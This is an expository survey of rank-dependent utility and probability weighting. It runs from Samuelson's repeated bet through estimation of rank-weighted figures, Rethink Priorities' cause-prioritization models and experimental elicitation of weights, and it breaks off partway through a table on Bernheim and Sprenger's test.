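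Paul Samuelson offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would take a hundred such bets. A hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and less than a 0.5% chance of an overall loss, so both answers seem sensible. Samuelson showed that expected utility rules out giving both for anyone who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series might lead to. Such a person would refuse the hundredth bet however the first 99 had gone, and so would prefer 99 bets to a hundred. By the same reasoning, they would prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

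RDU permits both answers. For the person whose utility equals money and whose weighting function is p², one bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25. Two bets pay 400, 100 or −200 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The weights are 1/16, 8/16 and 7/16, and the value is −12.50. Larger numbers of independent bets give:

| Number of bets | Value of all together | Value per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −25 | −25 |
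| 2 | −12.50 | −6.25 |
| 3 | 9.38 | 3.13 |
| 10 | 236 | 23.6 |
| 100 | 4,155 | 41.5 |
| 1,000 | 47,324 | 47.3 |

(Thoma gives 4,004.56 for a hundred bets. Squared weights give the higher figure in the table, but the argument works with either.)

The expected value grows in proportion to the number of bets. The amount she deducts for risk grows roughly with the square root of that number, because wins and losses partly cancel out. The value per bet therefore approaches the expected value of 50. Buchak has proved that this holds for repeated plays of any gamble under these conditions.

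If someone offers her one bet a day for a hundred days, and she learns each result before the next offer, the three kinds of chooser behave very differently. The sophisticated chooser knows that she will refuse on the last day, so the day before is in effect the last, and she refuses then too. She refuses every bet, and her certainty equivalent for the series of offers is 0. At the start she would pay up to about 4,155 for someone to force her to accept them all. The naive chooser accepts as long as at least three bets remain, then refuses the last two. The resolute chooser can plan to accept all hundred, so the offers are worth at least 4,155 to her. (A plan to stop after certain results might be worth a little more.)

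Thoma then argues that real life resembles the hundred offers. People decide every day how to travel to work and where to eat, often choosing between a safe option and a variable one. Suppose cycling is reliable, the train is a gamble, and the utilities are those of Samuelson's bet. The resolute person cycles if she plans two mornings at a time, but takes the train if she plans three. She also takes the train if she plans two journeys together with an equally risky lunch, even though lunch doesn't affect the journeys.

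Thoma uses a principle from the philosopher James M. Joyce to decide how many choices a person should count. A decision based on a simplified problem is rational only if the person can justifiably believe that she would make the same decision if the problem included everything relevant. For a resolute chooser, this includes the other risks that she will take in her life. Most of these many risks are small, so she should treat each one almost as an expected-utility maximiser would. She should therefore accept Samuelson's single bet, which means that RDU does not justify the refusal it seemed to explain.

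Sophisticated choosers who never know which offer will be the last may reach the same result, because they have no final refusal from which to reason backward.

A defender of RDU could let people consider as few or as many choices together as they like, or let them be resolute only sometimes. Thoma replies that almost any behaviour would then fit the same weighting function. The person with squared weights could accept all, some or none of the bets, depending on how she grouped them. But Buchak intends the function to describe a steady character trait, somewhere between prudence and adventurousness, and such a trait should rule out more behaviour than this.

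### How far the long run reaches

The long-run argument works only if the risks are largely independent and add up. If a single coin toss settled all hundred bets, they would be worth −2,500 in total, or −25 each, the same as a single bet. Stuart Armstrong made a version of the argument on LessWrong in 2009, for independent lotteries with limited spread. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that investment returns multiply instead of adding, so a good average return doesn't protect an investor in the same way.

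Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, accepts that the argument works in many cases, but finds four kinds of exception.

Under expected value theory, a sure 1 and an even chance of 2 or 0 are equally good, however often the choice recurs. The person who squares probabilities always prefers the sure amount. A hundred of the gambles together are worth about 94.4 to her, while taking the sure amount a hundred times is worth 100.

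Other choices involve unusually high stakes. Suppose the person has committed herself to Samuelson's hundred bets and can add one that is a hundred times larger, with an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $10,000. The large bet has an expected value of $5,000, but adding it lowers the value of the whole set from 4,155 to about 2,077. She refuses it because a hundred small bets do little to offset one large one. Choices about careers, houses and serious illness may be more like the large bet than the daily commute.

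The argument also fails for some attitudes to risk, even under expected utility. Some people's willingness to accept a bet doesn't depend on their wealth. For them, the certainty equivalents of independent bets add up, so if one bet is worth −25, a hundred like it are worth −2,500.

The last exception concerns people near the end of their lives, who have few decisions left. The person with squared weights refuses Samuelson's bet if she expects at most one more like it. This assumes she counts only the risks still ahead of her. If she is resolute and made her plan when young, she may have to keep accepting such bets.

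Stefánsson (2018) examines a different argument that refusing Samuelson's bet is irrational, and finds that it depends on an assumption that people who think risk aversion can be rational should doubt. Despite these replies, Thoma still has a strong case about small, frequent and independent risks, which include Samuelson's bet but not Allais's lotteries, where the prizes are in the millions. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, points out that almost nobody faces Allais's choices, and defends them as thought experiments that people should take at face value. They are meant to isolate a kind of reasoning that expected utility leaves out, and they can do this even if that reasoning has little effect on how someone should travel to work.

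## Reading a rank-weighted figure as a statistic

An analyst can learn from a certainty equivalent computed with decision weights without knowing whether anyone would keep to the plan it values. If utility is linear in money, the figure is a weighted average of the outcomes, sorted from best to worst, and so a statistic like the mean or the median. If utility is curved, the weighted average is of the utilities instead. Actuaries call such figures distortion risk measures. *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* (2014) notes that insurers interpret them as prices for single risks, while in finance they represent the capital an institution has to hold.

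An analyst can explain in a sentence what this average means under some weighting functions, but not under the inverse-S functions that experimenters usually fit.

### The worse of two draws

With w(p) = p², the certainty equivalent is the expected value of the worse of two independent draws from the lottery. If one draw has probability p of being at least some amount, the worse of two draws has probability p² of being at least that amount, because both draws must reach it.

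For example, if a gamble with an even chance of 4 or 0 is played twice, both plays pay 4 with probability 1/4, and otherwise the worse play pays 0. The worse play therefore pays 1 on average, which is the gamble's certainty equivalent. If the outcomes are instead 9, 3 and 0, all equally likely, there are nine equally likely pairs of draws. The worse draw is 9 in one pair, 3 in three and 0 in five, so the decision weights are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9.

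The figure also equals the mean minus half the average gap between two draws. *Generalized Gini's mean difference through distortions and copulas, and related minimizing problems* (2023) uses the underlying identity, that the gap between two numbers is their sum minus twice the smaller one. Taking averages and rearranging shows that the expected smaller number is the mean minus half the expected gap. Two plays of the even chance of 4 or 0 differ by 4 half the time, so the average gap is 2. The mean is also 2, so the figure is 2 − 1 = 1.

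Statisticians call this average gap Gini's mean difference. Half of it, divided by the mean, is the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. For payoffs that are never negative, the certainty equivalent is therefore the mean times (1 − the Gini index). The even chance of 4 or 0 has a mean of 2 and a Gini index of 0.5, so its certainty equivalent is 1.

Cao, Hu and Hu (2026) point out in *Estimation, Sensitivity Analysis, and Optimization of Distortion Risk Measures via Simulation* that p³ gives the expected worst of three draws, and so on for higher powers. The optimistic function 2p − p² gives the expected better of two draws, which is 3 for the same gamble. An analyst who finds squaring too severe can average p and p², which gives the mean minus a quarter of the average gap between two draws.

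### The average of the worst tail

Expected shortfall reflects a different kind of pessimism, because it averages only the worst 5% of outcomes. *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk* (2024) describes it as the most widely used risk measure in practice. Its weighting function stays at 0 until p reaches 0.95, then rises in a straight line to 1, so each outcome in the worst 5% gets a weight of twenty times its probability.

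If we instead average only the worst half of the lottery over 9, 3 and 0, we include the whole 1/3 chance of 0 and half of the 1/3 chance of 3, and get 1. An analyst can explain this figure to almost anyone, but raising the 9 to 900 wouldn't change it, because w is flat over the best half. A mixture of the mean and the tail average would rise, and its weighting function also consists of straight lines.

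Finance books usually describe losses, so higher numbers are worse and the "upper tail" contains the worst outcomes. Pessimism then corresponds to a concave function, for the same reason as when an author weights from the worst outcome upward.

### Why an inverse-S function has no plain reading

An inverse-S function adds weight to both the best and worst outcomes, so a wider spread can raise or lower the figure. The figure is therefore neither an average of the worst cases nor the mean minus a penalty for spread. A figure of 50 for a lottery with a mean of 50 could come from someone who ignores risk, or from someone whose hope for the best outcome happens to cancel her fear of the worst.

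Cao and colleagues prove that even a more elaborate game with draws can't produce the same number for the usual formulas. A figure can equal the average result of a fixed calculation on a fixed number of draws, whatever the lottery, only if w consists of finitely many polynomial pieces. This is true even if the calculation can use certain percentiles of the lottery as known inputs. Tversky and Kahneman's function isn't of this kind, and neither is Prelec's, except in special cases such as p².

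The inverse-S shape itself is not the obstacle. The average of the best and the worst of three draws corresponds to

w(p) = p³ − 1.5p² + 1.5p

which is concave up to 1/2 and convex after it. But this curve is much gentler than the ones fitted to people's choices. It gives a 1% chance of the best outcome a weight of about 1.5%, compared with 5.5% under Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for gains. Analysts can also approximate the usual formulas with polynomials of high degree, as Cao and colleagues do, but "a certain combination of the sorted results of forty draws" is no longer a plain reading.

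### Sort, weight, sum

Analysts often have thousands of simulated results instead of a short list of outcomes. The plain average of the results estimates the mean, but it cannot estimate a rank-weighted figure. As *Bandit algorithms to emulate human decision making using probabilistic distortions* (2016) explains, the results come from the true distribution, while the figure refers to a distorted one. The calculation needs three steps:

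1. Sort the n results from best to worst.
2. Give the i-th best result the weight w(i/n) − w((i − 1)/n).
3. Multiply each result by its weight, and add.

In *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015) use a version of this procedure with separate weights for gains and losses to set traffic signals according to how travellers feel about delays.

Suppose a simulation produces 8, 3, 12, 5 and 2. With squared probabilities, the calculation is:

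| Result | Rank | Weight | Result × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1/25 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 2 | 3/25 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 3 | 5/25 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 7/25 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 5 | 9/25 | 0.72 |

The sum is 4, and the plain mean is 6.

Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate because it treats the simulated results as if they were the whole lottery. The estimate is biased because w is non-linear, so its average over many repeated simulations would not equal the true figure. When w squares the probability, for example, the simulated frequency of an event is right on average, but because it varies between simulations, its square is on average higher than the square of the true probability.

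For the even chance of 4 or 0, the average plug-in estimate from n results is 1 + 1/n. The average is 2 for one result, which is the gamble's mean. It falls to 1.1 for ten results and 1.001 for a thousand. The bias is therefore negligible in a large simulation but not in, say, ten years of company accounts.

In the two-draw reading, squared weights average the smaller number over all 25 ways of pairing the five results. Five of these pairs match a result with itself and have no gap, so the estimate is biased and understates the spread. Leaving them out removes the bias. The weights from best to worst become 0, 1/10, 2/10, 3/10 and 4/10, and the estimate falls from 4 to 3.5. By Cao and colleagues' theorem, no similar correction with a fixed number of draws works for every lottery under the usual inverse-S functions.

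A pessimist's w is convex, which makes the plug-in estimate too high on average. Pitera and Schmidt (2016), in *Unbiased estimation of risk*, similarly find that typical plug-in estimates systematically understate risk, although they define bias differently, using economic principles. An inverse-S function can bias the estimate in either direction.

### When rare results dominate

The second estimation problem is worse. Tversky and Kahneman's function is infinitely steep at 0, so the ratio of the best outcome's weight to its probability grows as that outcome gets rarer. With their parameter of 0.61, a best outcome with probability 0.001 gets a weight of about 0.014, or 14 times its probability. At one in a million, the ratio is about 220.

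Consider a project that pays 100 and has a 0.001 chance of paying another 10,000. Its mean is 110, and its value with these weights is about 245. An analyst who simulates it 1,000 times will see something like this:

| Times the prize occurs | Probability | Estimated mean | Estimated weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 37% | 110 | 245 |
| 2 | 18% | 120 | 318 |

More than a third of the time, the simulation never produces the prize. The estimated mean is then 10 too low, which may not matter much, but the weighted value is 145 too low. The weighted estimates average about 217 over many such simulations, so they are also substantially biased, this time downward.

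Prashanth and colleagues calculate how many draws guarantee a given accuracy. If the slope of w is bounded, halving the permitted error takes four times as many draws, as it does for an ordinary mean. If w behaves like p^0.61 near 0, halving the error takes nearly ten times as many by their formula. The formula covers the worst case, and many lotteries need fewer draws.

The true figure can be infinite even when the mean is finite. In Prashanth and colleagues' example, the chance of getting more than z is 1/z² for every z above 1, and w(p) is the cube root of p. The mean is 2, but the weighted value is infinite. The same happens under Tversky and Kahneman's function if the chance of getting more than z is 1/z^1.5, which has a mean of 3. A simulation would still produce a finite number every time, and the analyst couldn't tell from that number alone that the true figure is infinite. The number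 would tend to grow as she added more runs. A simple precaution is to recompute the figure without the best few results and see how much it falls.

### Two projects worth 1 each

Rank-weighted figures don't always add up the way means do. If two projects each have a mean of 2, the two together have a mean of 4, however they are related.

For the person with linear utility and w(p) = p², take two projects that each offer an even chance of 4 or 0. Each is worth 1 by itself. Their combined value depends on how they are related:

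| Relation between the projects | Possible totals | Mean | Value together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay on the same result | 8 or 0, equally likely | 4 | 2 |
| Independent | 8 (1/4), 4 (1/2), 0 (1/4) | 4 | 2.5 |
| One pays exactly when the other does not | 4 for certain | 4 | 4 |

The average gap between two draws of the total is 4 in the first case, 3 in the second and 0 in the third. Subtracting half the gap from the mean gives the last column. If she already has one project, the other is worth an extra 1, 1.5 or 3 to her, depending on the case, so no single figure for the second project can give its added value in all three.

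The values add in the first case because the projects are comonotonic. The possible states rank in the same order in each project, so each state has the same weight in the total as in the separate projects, and adding weighted averages that use the same weights gives the weighted average of the sums. *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* also gives the converse, that under a few standard conditions rank-weighted averages are the only risk measures that add for all comonotonic risks. With curved utility, the values don't add even for comonotonic projects, as is also true under expected utility.

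Huang (2025), in *Partial comonotonicity and distortion riskmetrics*, shows that for the figures of two risks to add, the risks need to rank states the same way only where w bends. Expected shortfall for the worst 5% adds if the same 5% of states are the worst for both risks, regardless of the order within or outside that group. For the mean, w is a straight line, so the figures always add. The function p² bends everywhere, so its figures add only for fully comonotonic risks.

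With a convex w, adding separate figures can understate the combined value but never overstates it. With an inverse-S function, the sum can be too low or too high. Under Tversky and Kahneman's function, two projects like those in the table are worth about 1.7 each but 4 together if one pays exactly when the other does not, so the sum is too low. A 1% chance of 100 is worth about 5.5, but two such chances that can't both come up amount to a single 2% chance of 100, which is worth only 8.1, so the sum is too high.

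### Contributions and subgroups

Analysts can safely break a mean down into contributions from each outcome, because each outcome contributes its amount times its probability. With rank-dependent weights, an outcome's contribution can change even when its amount and probability stay the same.

Suppose a project pays 9 in a boom, 3 in a normal year and 0 in a slump, with equal chances. With squared probabilities it is worth 2, with 1 coming from the boom and 1 from the normal year. The government then guarantees a payment of 6 in a slump. The project is now worth 4.67, with 1 coming from the boom, 2 from the slump and 1.67 from the normal year. The normal year still pays 3 with probability 1/3, but it is now the worst case, so its weight has risen from 3/9 to 5/9. A chart of these contributions would suggest that the guarantee improved normal years, even though it pays nothing in them.

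The figure for a whole set can't always be worked out from the figures for its subgroups either. Suppose half of an analyst's simulations assume high growth and all give 10, and the other half assume low growth and all give 2. The figures for the two halves average 6, but the figure for the whole set is 4, because the worse of two draws is 2 whenever at least one comes from the low-growth half. The subgroup figures don't reflect differences between results in different groups. Weighting the two figures by rank would give the right answer here, but not when the groups overlap, as the earlier coin toss between two prospects worth 1 showed. The analyst then has to sort all the individual results together.

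### A comparison of charitable causes

*How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a 2023 report by Laura Duffy for the think tank Rethink Priorities, uses rank-weighted figures to compare ways of giving money away. It covers anti-malaria nets, road safety laws, campaigns for hens and shrimp, and projects to reduce existential risks such as human extinction. It measures benefits in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted, roughly years of healthy human life saved, with conversions for animals.

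Duffy applied rank-dependent weights in two ways. One follows Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) and ranks states of the world, such as those where hens suffer greatly or a catastrophe destroys the future. The other, developed with Hayley Clatterbuck, ranks the differences a donation might make, from most harmful to most beneficial. Duffy's report also includes methods that don't depend on rank.

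The table below shows some of the scores, as Rethink Priorities revised them in November 2023. Each score is a power of ten, in units of benefit per $1,000 spent, so 3 means a thousand units and −3 means minus a thousand. The weighted columns assume moderate risk aversion.

| Intervention | Mean | Ranking differences made | Ranking states of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier existential-risk project, long-term effects | 5.0 | −5.3 | 4.3 |
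| More conservative existential-risk project, long-term effects | 4.6 | −3.8 | 3.9 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Anti-malaria nets | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The net figures barely change. The riskier project has the best score in two columns and the worst in the third, although both weighted columns use the same kind of formula. When the analyst ranks outcomes by the difference the project makes, the possibility that it backfires ranks last and receives extra weight. When she ranks states of the world, a catastrophe is among the worst states, so making one less likely counts for a lot. The choice of what to rank therefore matters here at least as much as the decision to weight by rank.

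The project's mean is positive, at about 100,000 DALYs averted per $1,000. Its score of −5.3 is negative because rank weighting gives the bad possibilities more weight than their probabilities. A reader could easily misread that score as meaning that the project is expected to do harm.

Each score in the last column is the weighted value of the world with the donation minus the weighted value without it, so reading it as the donation's certainty equivalent is a different mistake. For the two projects above, the same subtraction gives the second a value of 1, 1.5 or 3, depending on what the first one does. Duffy warns that units can differ between methods and that scores are best compared within a column.

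The strength of the weighting is also easier to judge in an example than as a parameter. Someone who maximises expected lives saved would accept a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people over saving 10 for certain. Duffy reports that for someone who would require at least a 3% chance, ranking differences made counts against every existential-risk project in the study. Squaring probabilities would be harsher, since it requires 10%. (Among power functions, the 3% threshold corresponds to p^1.3, which lies between the mean and the worse of two draws.)

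A donor also cannot add up the scores to value a set of donations, because a long series of independent bets can look much better together than one at a time. Duffy lists diversification and repeated giving as questions for future research.

The November revision mostly affected presentation. The original table rounded scores to whole numbers, so only the colour of the cell showed whether a 0 was slightly positive or slightly negative. The revised table shows one decimal place. Rethink Priorities also corrected an error in the estimate for stunning shrimp before slaughter, which rose from about 30 to 38 DALYs averted per $1,000, and updated the figure for the burden of malaria, with no noticeable effect on the results.

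### The 2026 successor

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among other funds using a new model. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round distributed more than $700,000.

Two of the new risk profiles in Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* depend on rank, although the profiles no longer include the two rank-dependent methods from 2023. The "Upside Skeptical" profile gives full weight to simulated outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile. Above that, the weight falls to 1% of its full level at the 99th percentile and to zero by the 99.9th. After the model rescales the weights, the best 2.5% of outcomes have a total weight of about 0.3%, so the figure is close to the average of the worst 97.5% of simulations. The "Combined" profile applies the same weights and also multiplies harmful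 outcomes by five.

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives the example of a donor who cares about people in the far future. With plain means, the biosecurity fund Sentinel Bio scores 1.12 × 10³¹ and GiveWell, which funds global health, scores 20,024. Under the sceptical profile, Sentinel Bio falls to −5.18 × 10²⁹, while GiveWell falls only to 19,796. All of a $10 million budget moves from Sentinel Bio to GiveWell.

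The walkthrough's score is negative because the profile discards most of the good outcomes and keeps all of the harmful ones. The walkthrough misreads the statistic when it says that the model treats the most likely outcome as slightly harmful. Suppose a project has a 2% chance of doing 1,000 units of good, a 1% chance of doing 100 units of harm and a 97% chance of doing nothing. Its most likely outcome is 0 and its mean is 19, but its score under this profile is about −0.3.

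The walkthrough also adds risk-weighted values across time periods and kinds of effect. For example, a fund's figure for its first five years is added to its figure for the period after 500 years. The sum does not, in general, equal the weighted value of the fund's total effect. By Huang's result, the two are equal if the same simulations make up the top 2.5% in every period, in the same order. The order below the top 2.5% doesn't matter because w is straight there. The error may be small for extinction-risk funds, because one period dominates the total, and for GiveWell, because its best simulations are not much better than the rest.

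Rethink Priorities' later *Methodology* page separates scepticism about extreme estimates from aversion to risk, and says the model reduces each fund's distribution to a single score. The addition problem disappears if the model totals a fund's effects within each simulation before weighting them. The page calls the 97.5% threshold "a judgment call" and says a different one would have changed the results.

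### What a report should state

Rethink Priorities has said that it will continue to calculate expected values and will use other theories alongside them. This is good practice for anyone who publishes a rank-weighted figure, whatever they think about whether such weights belong in policy. To make the figure interpretable, a report should state:

1. The weighting function and its direction. Squaring the probability of doing at least as well values an even chance of 4 or 0 at 1, while squaring the probability of doing at least as badly values it at 3.
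2. The utility scale. The certainty equivalent depends on the curvature of utility as well as on the weights.
3. The grouping of outcomes. The reader needs to know what counts as a final outcome, and whether the analyst averaged or valued any outcomes together before ranking them.
4. The set of risks counted together. This includes whether the figure describes a project alone or its addition to something else, and how the analyst assumed that the risks are related.
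5. The plain mean of the same outcomes. The mean can be added and averaged safely, and its distance from the certainty equivalent shows how much the weights and the utility scale have changed the answer.

If the figure comes from a simulation, the report should also give the number of runs. A complete entry for one of the two projects above could be this short: "The certainty equivalent is 1 and the mean is 2. We squared the probability of getting at least each payoff, took utility as linear in money, used ungrouped final payoffs, and valued the project alone."

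## Inferring probability weights from stated certainty equivalents

A person's utility and weighting functions determine her certainty equivalent for any lottery. Experimenters have to work backwards, inferring both functions from the certainty equivalents people state, and answers to the easiest questions don't provide enough information to do this.

One person might have utility √x and not weight probabilities, while another has linear utility and squares probabilities. Both would state a certainty equivalent of 100p² for a gamble that pays 100 with probability p and nothing otherwise. Their answers match at every p, so asking about more probabilities can't distinguish them.

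The two people do value an even chance of 200 or 100 differently. The average of √200 and √100 is about 12.07, so the first person values the gamble at about 12.07², or 146. The second values it at 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 100 = 125. Both valued an even chance of 100 or 0 at 25, which is 25 below its mean, so both had a risk premium of 25. Adding 100 to each payoff leaves the second person's premium at 25, because her weights haven't changed. The first person's premium shrinks to about 4, because the square-root curve is much straighter between 100 and 200 than between 0 and 100.

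The same problem affects every lottery with a single non-zero prize. If we raise both w and u to the same power, all the certainty equivalents stay the same. In Prelec's two-parameter formula, exp(−β(−ln p)^α), this changes β but not α. We can therefore use such lotteries to estimate α, which determines how strongly the curve bends into an inverse S, but not to tell how much of a person's caution comes from β and how much from her utility.

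*Theory as data compression* (2026) points out that the number of answer patterns a model can accommodate depends on the lotteries in the experiment as well as the model's formula. An unbalanced set of lotteries can therefore favour one model over another.

### Valuing 165 lotteries

Richard Gonzalez and George Wu designed an experiment to separate the utility function from the probability weighting function, published in 1999 as *On the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function*. They crossed 15 pairs of payoffs with 11 probabilities between 1% and 99%. Eight pairs included a zero payoff, such as $100 or $0, and seven had two positive payoffs, such as $200 or $150. Participants chose between each lottery and a series of sure amounts, and the point where they switched gave the certainty equivalent.

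Under RDU, each answer has to satisfy

u(CE) = w(p)u(higher payoff) + [1 − w(p)]u(lower payoff)

The experiment uses nine amounts of money. If we set the utility of $0 at 0 and of $800 at 1, we have seven utilities and eleven weights to estimate from 165 answers. The weight for a 25% chance has to be the same for all 15 pairs of payoffs, and the utility of $100 has to be the same at all 11 probabilities. These restrictions let us separate utility from weighting.

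The median answers gave a clear inverse-S curve, but the ten participants differed so much that this curve is a poor guide to any one of them. Gonzalez and Wu fitted the function δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ], in which γ measures sensitivity to changes in probability and δ raises or lowers the whole curve. Their estimates of γ ranged from 0.15 to 0.89, and the weight of an even chance, δ/(1 + δ), ranged from about 0.17 to 0.60.

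A meta-analysis of published estimates puts average sensitivity to probability at 0.68, where 1 would mean no inverse-S distortion. The same answers can give different estimates under different methods. Kpegli, Corgnet and Zylbersztejn reanalysed Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 data with fewer assumptions about the shapes of the curves, and found less probability weighting than the original analysis.

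### Measuring utility without knowing the weights

The trade-off method avoids estimating the utility function and the probability weighting function at the same time. The experimenter asks what amount x would make an even chance of x or 0 as good as an even chance of 100 or 36. She then replaces the 100 with the answer and asks again.

| Person | Start | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
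| Square-root utility, no weighting | 100 | 256 | 484 |
| Linear utility, squared probabilities | 100 | 208 | 316 |

In each question, a higher good payoff makes up for losing 36 in the bad case. The good payoff always ranks first and the bad one second, so the weights are the same both times and cancel out. The two increases in the good payoff must therefore be equal in utility. The second person's increases are both 108, so her utility is linear. The first person's are 156 and 228, so each extra unit of money is worth less to her than the one before.

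Once the experimenter knows a person's utility function, a single certainty equivalent gives the weight for the probability tested. Suppose two people each value an even chance of 100 or 0 at 25. The one with linear utility gives the chance of winning 100 a weight of 25/100 = 0.25. The one with square-root utility gives it a weight of √25/√100 = 0.5, which equals the probability.

One weakness is that an error in the first answer carries over into the second question. Another is that the payoffs keep growing, so if a person's weights depend on the range of payoffs she is offered, her weights no longer cancel. *Range-Fixed Trade-Off Method* (2026) proposes a modified procedure to limit this problem.

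Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026), in *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, measure the part of risk attitude that comes from utility by dividing the utility a person would lose if a gamble went badly by the utility she would gain if it went well. Under expected utility, this ratio equals the lowest odds of winning at which she would gamble.

If our two people each have 100 and can win or lose 100, the ratio is 2.41 for square-root utility and 1 for linear utility. Both would want at least a 71% chance of winning, the first because of her utility and the second because of her weights. If they start with 200 instead, the first wants only 57%, while the second still wants 71%. The ratio separates the two effects by definition, but an experimenter can't infer it from a stated threshold. She has to measure utility first, for example with the trade-off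 method.

### Preferences that vary from one answer to the next

People often give different certainty equivalents when asked about the same lottery twice. Analysts usually assume that each person has one correct answer and makes errors around it that average to zero. Wilcox (2017), in *Random expected utility and certainty equivalents*, considers the possibility that the preferences themselves vary.

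Suppose a person always follows expected utility, but her utility function is √x two-thirds of the time and x² the rest of the time. She never weights probabilities. Her certainty equivalents for a chance of 100 are:

| Chance of 100 | When utility is √x | When utility is x² | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 22.4 | 7.6 |
| 25% | 6.25 | 50 | 20.8 |
| 50% | 25 | 70.7 | 40.2 |
| 95% | 90.25 | 97.5 | 92.7 |

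The average power in her utility function is 1, so an analyst might reasonably treat her utility as linear. He would then read the last column as decision weights of 0.076, 0.208, 0.402 and 0.927, and conclude that she overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones.

This happens because the answers can't go below 0 or above 100. When the chance is 5%, her cautious answers can be only slightly below 5, but her bold ones can be far above it. When the chance is 95%, there is more room below 95 than above it. Wilcox even found a family of distributions for the random power that makes the average certainty equivalents match Prelec's two-parameter inverse-S function exactly.

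Medians avoid the problem in this example. Her median answers are those in the √x column, which expected utility with square-root utility explains completely. But medians aren't a general solution. In the working-paper version, Wilcox (2016) simulated people who valued Gonzalez and Wu's 165 lotteries and never weighted probabilities. Half of the simulations gave each person fixed preferences with ordinary errors, and the other half gave each person randomly varying preferences. Wilcox then tried four ways of estimating weights:

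| Method | Fixed preferences with errors | Varying preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, Tversky and Kahneman's function | Almost no bias | False inverse S |
| Maximum likelihood, two-parameter function | Almost no bias | False inverse S |
| A separate weight for each probability | False inverse S | False inverse S |
| Medians, Tversky and Kahneman's function | Bias in the opposite direction | No bias |

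None of the methods works in both cases, so the analyst has to know where the variation comes from before choosing one. The third method, modelled on Gonzalez and Wu's with several differences, makes the fewest assumptions about the curves and was the only one to produce a false inverse S in both cases.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid find a related problem when the weighting function varies. They suppose that a person's weights follow Prelec's formula, with an α that changes at random and is as likely to be above 1 as below it. Her departures from EU are then balanced, but a test for the common ratio effect based on her valuations is still biased, while their stricter test based on direct choices is not.

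Wilcox says the result complicates the interpretation of certainty equivalents but doesn't undermine it. Randomly varying expected utility can't explain many of the violations of expected utility found in direct choices. It also makes a testable prediction. If only the power in the utility function varies, −ln(CE/prize) should have the same spread relative to its mean for every lottery with one prize, with or without probability weighting.

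Testing this requires each person to value the same lotteries more than twice, and few experiments have done that. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) describes a larger dataset with Gonzalez and Wu's design, covering 75 people. The 51 people who completed the most valuations gave 330 each, only enough for two per lottery.

### The standard gamble in medicine

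Health economists make a similar inference when they put a number on a state of health. In the standard gamble, a patient chooses between living with a condition for certain and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills her. Under EU, the p at which she is indifferent is the condition's utility, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. Economists then use this utility to calculate quality-adjusted life years, so ten years with a condition of utility 0.9 count as nine.

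If the patient weights probabilities, the utility is w(p) instead of p. Suppose her answer is 90%. With Tversky and Kahneman's function and their estimate for gains, w(0.9) is about 0.71, so ten years with the condition count as about 7.1 quality-adjusted life years instead of 9. The benefit of a cure that lasts ten years rises from 1 quality-adjusted life year to about 2.9, which could easily change a decision about whether to fund it. For a severe condition with a threshold of 10%, the correction raises the utility from 0.10 to about 0.19.

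In *Explaining Distortions in Utility Elicitation through the Rank-Dependent Model for Risky Choices*, Wakker and Stiggelbout (1995) proposed using the rank-dependent model to explain how the gamble itself distorts patients' answers and to correct those answers.

Analysts can detect a distortion without knowing w by measuring the same condition in two ways. Suppose a patient squares probabilities and has utilities of 0.81 for a mild condition and 0.36 for a severe one. In gambles between full health and death, her thresholds are 90% and 60%. The analyst can also compare the mild condition with a gamble between full health and the severe condition, for which her threshold is about 84%. Under EU, this second method gives the mild condition a utility of 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.6, or about 0.94, instead of the 0.90 from the first method. Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues reported a systematic discrepancy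 between such methods in 1982.

Later corrections also allow for loss aversion. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed one in 2001. It assumes that the patient treats her current condition as the reference point, full health as a gain and death as a loss. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, in which losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, an answer of 90% corresponds to a utility of about 0.65.

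These corrections use average parameters, but individuals differ. If a patient doesn't weight probabilities and has no loss aversion, her answer of 90% was already accurate, and correcting it introduces an error. The correction is therefore easier to defend when estimating the average for a large group than when choosing one patient's treatment.

### Moving one outcome past another

All the lotteries so far have had at most two outcomes. For gains, the 1979 version of prospect theory values such lotteries exactly as RDU does, so their certainty equivalents can show that people weight probabilities but not that the weights depend on rank. Testing for rank dependence requires lotteries with at least three outcomes.

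In *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) designed a direct test using lotteries that pay $24 with probability 0.3, a third amount X with probability p, and $18 otherwise. They raised the $24 to $29 and found the reduction k in the $18 that made the new lottery exactly as good as the old. If utility is roughly linear over these amounts, k/5 is the weight of the $24 divided by the weight of the $18.

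They then changed X. It was $30 or more in some questions, so the $24 ranked second, and between $19 and $23 in others, so the $24 ranked first. According to RDU, the $18 should keep the same weight because it was always the worst outcome, while the $24 should have a weight of w(p + 0.3) − w(p) when X is above it and w(0.3) when X is below it.

The table below shows the predictions for linear utility and Tversky and Kahneman's function with γ = 0.715, the value that best fitted these participants' valuations of simpler lotteries:

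| Probability of X | k when X is below $24 | k when X is above $29 |
|---|---|---|
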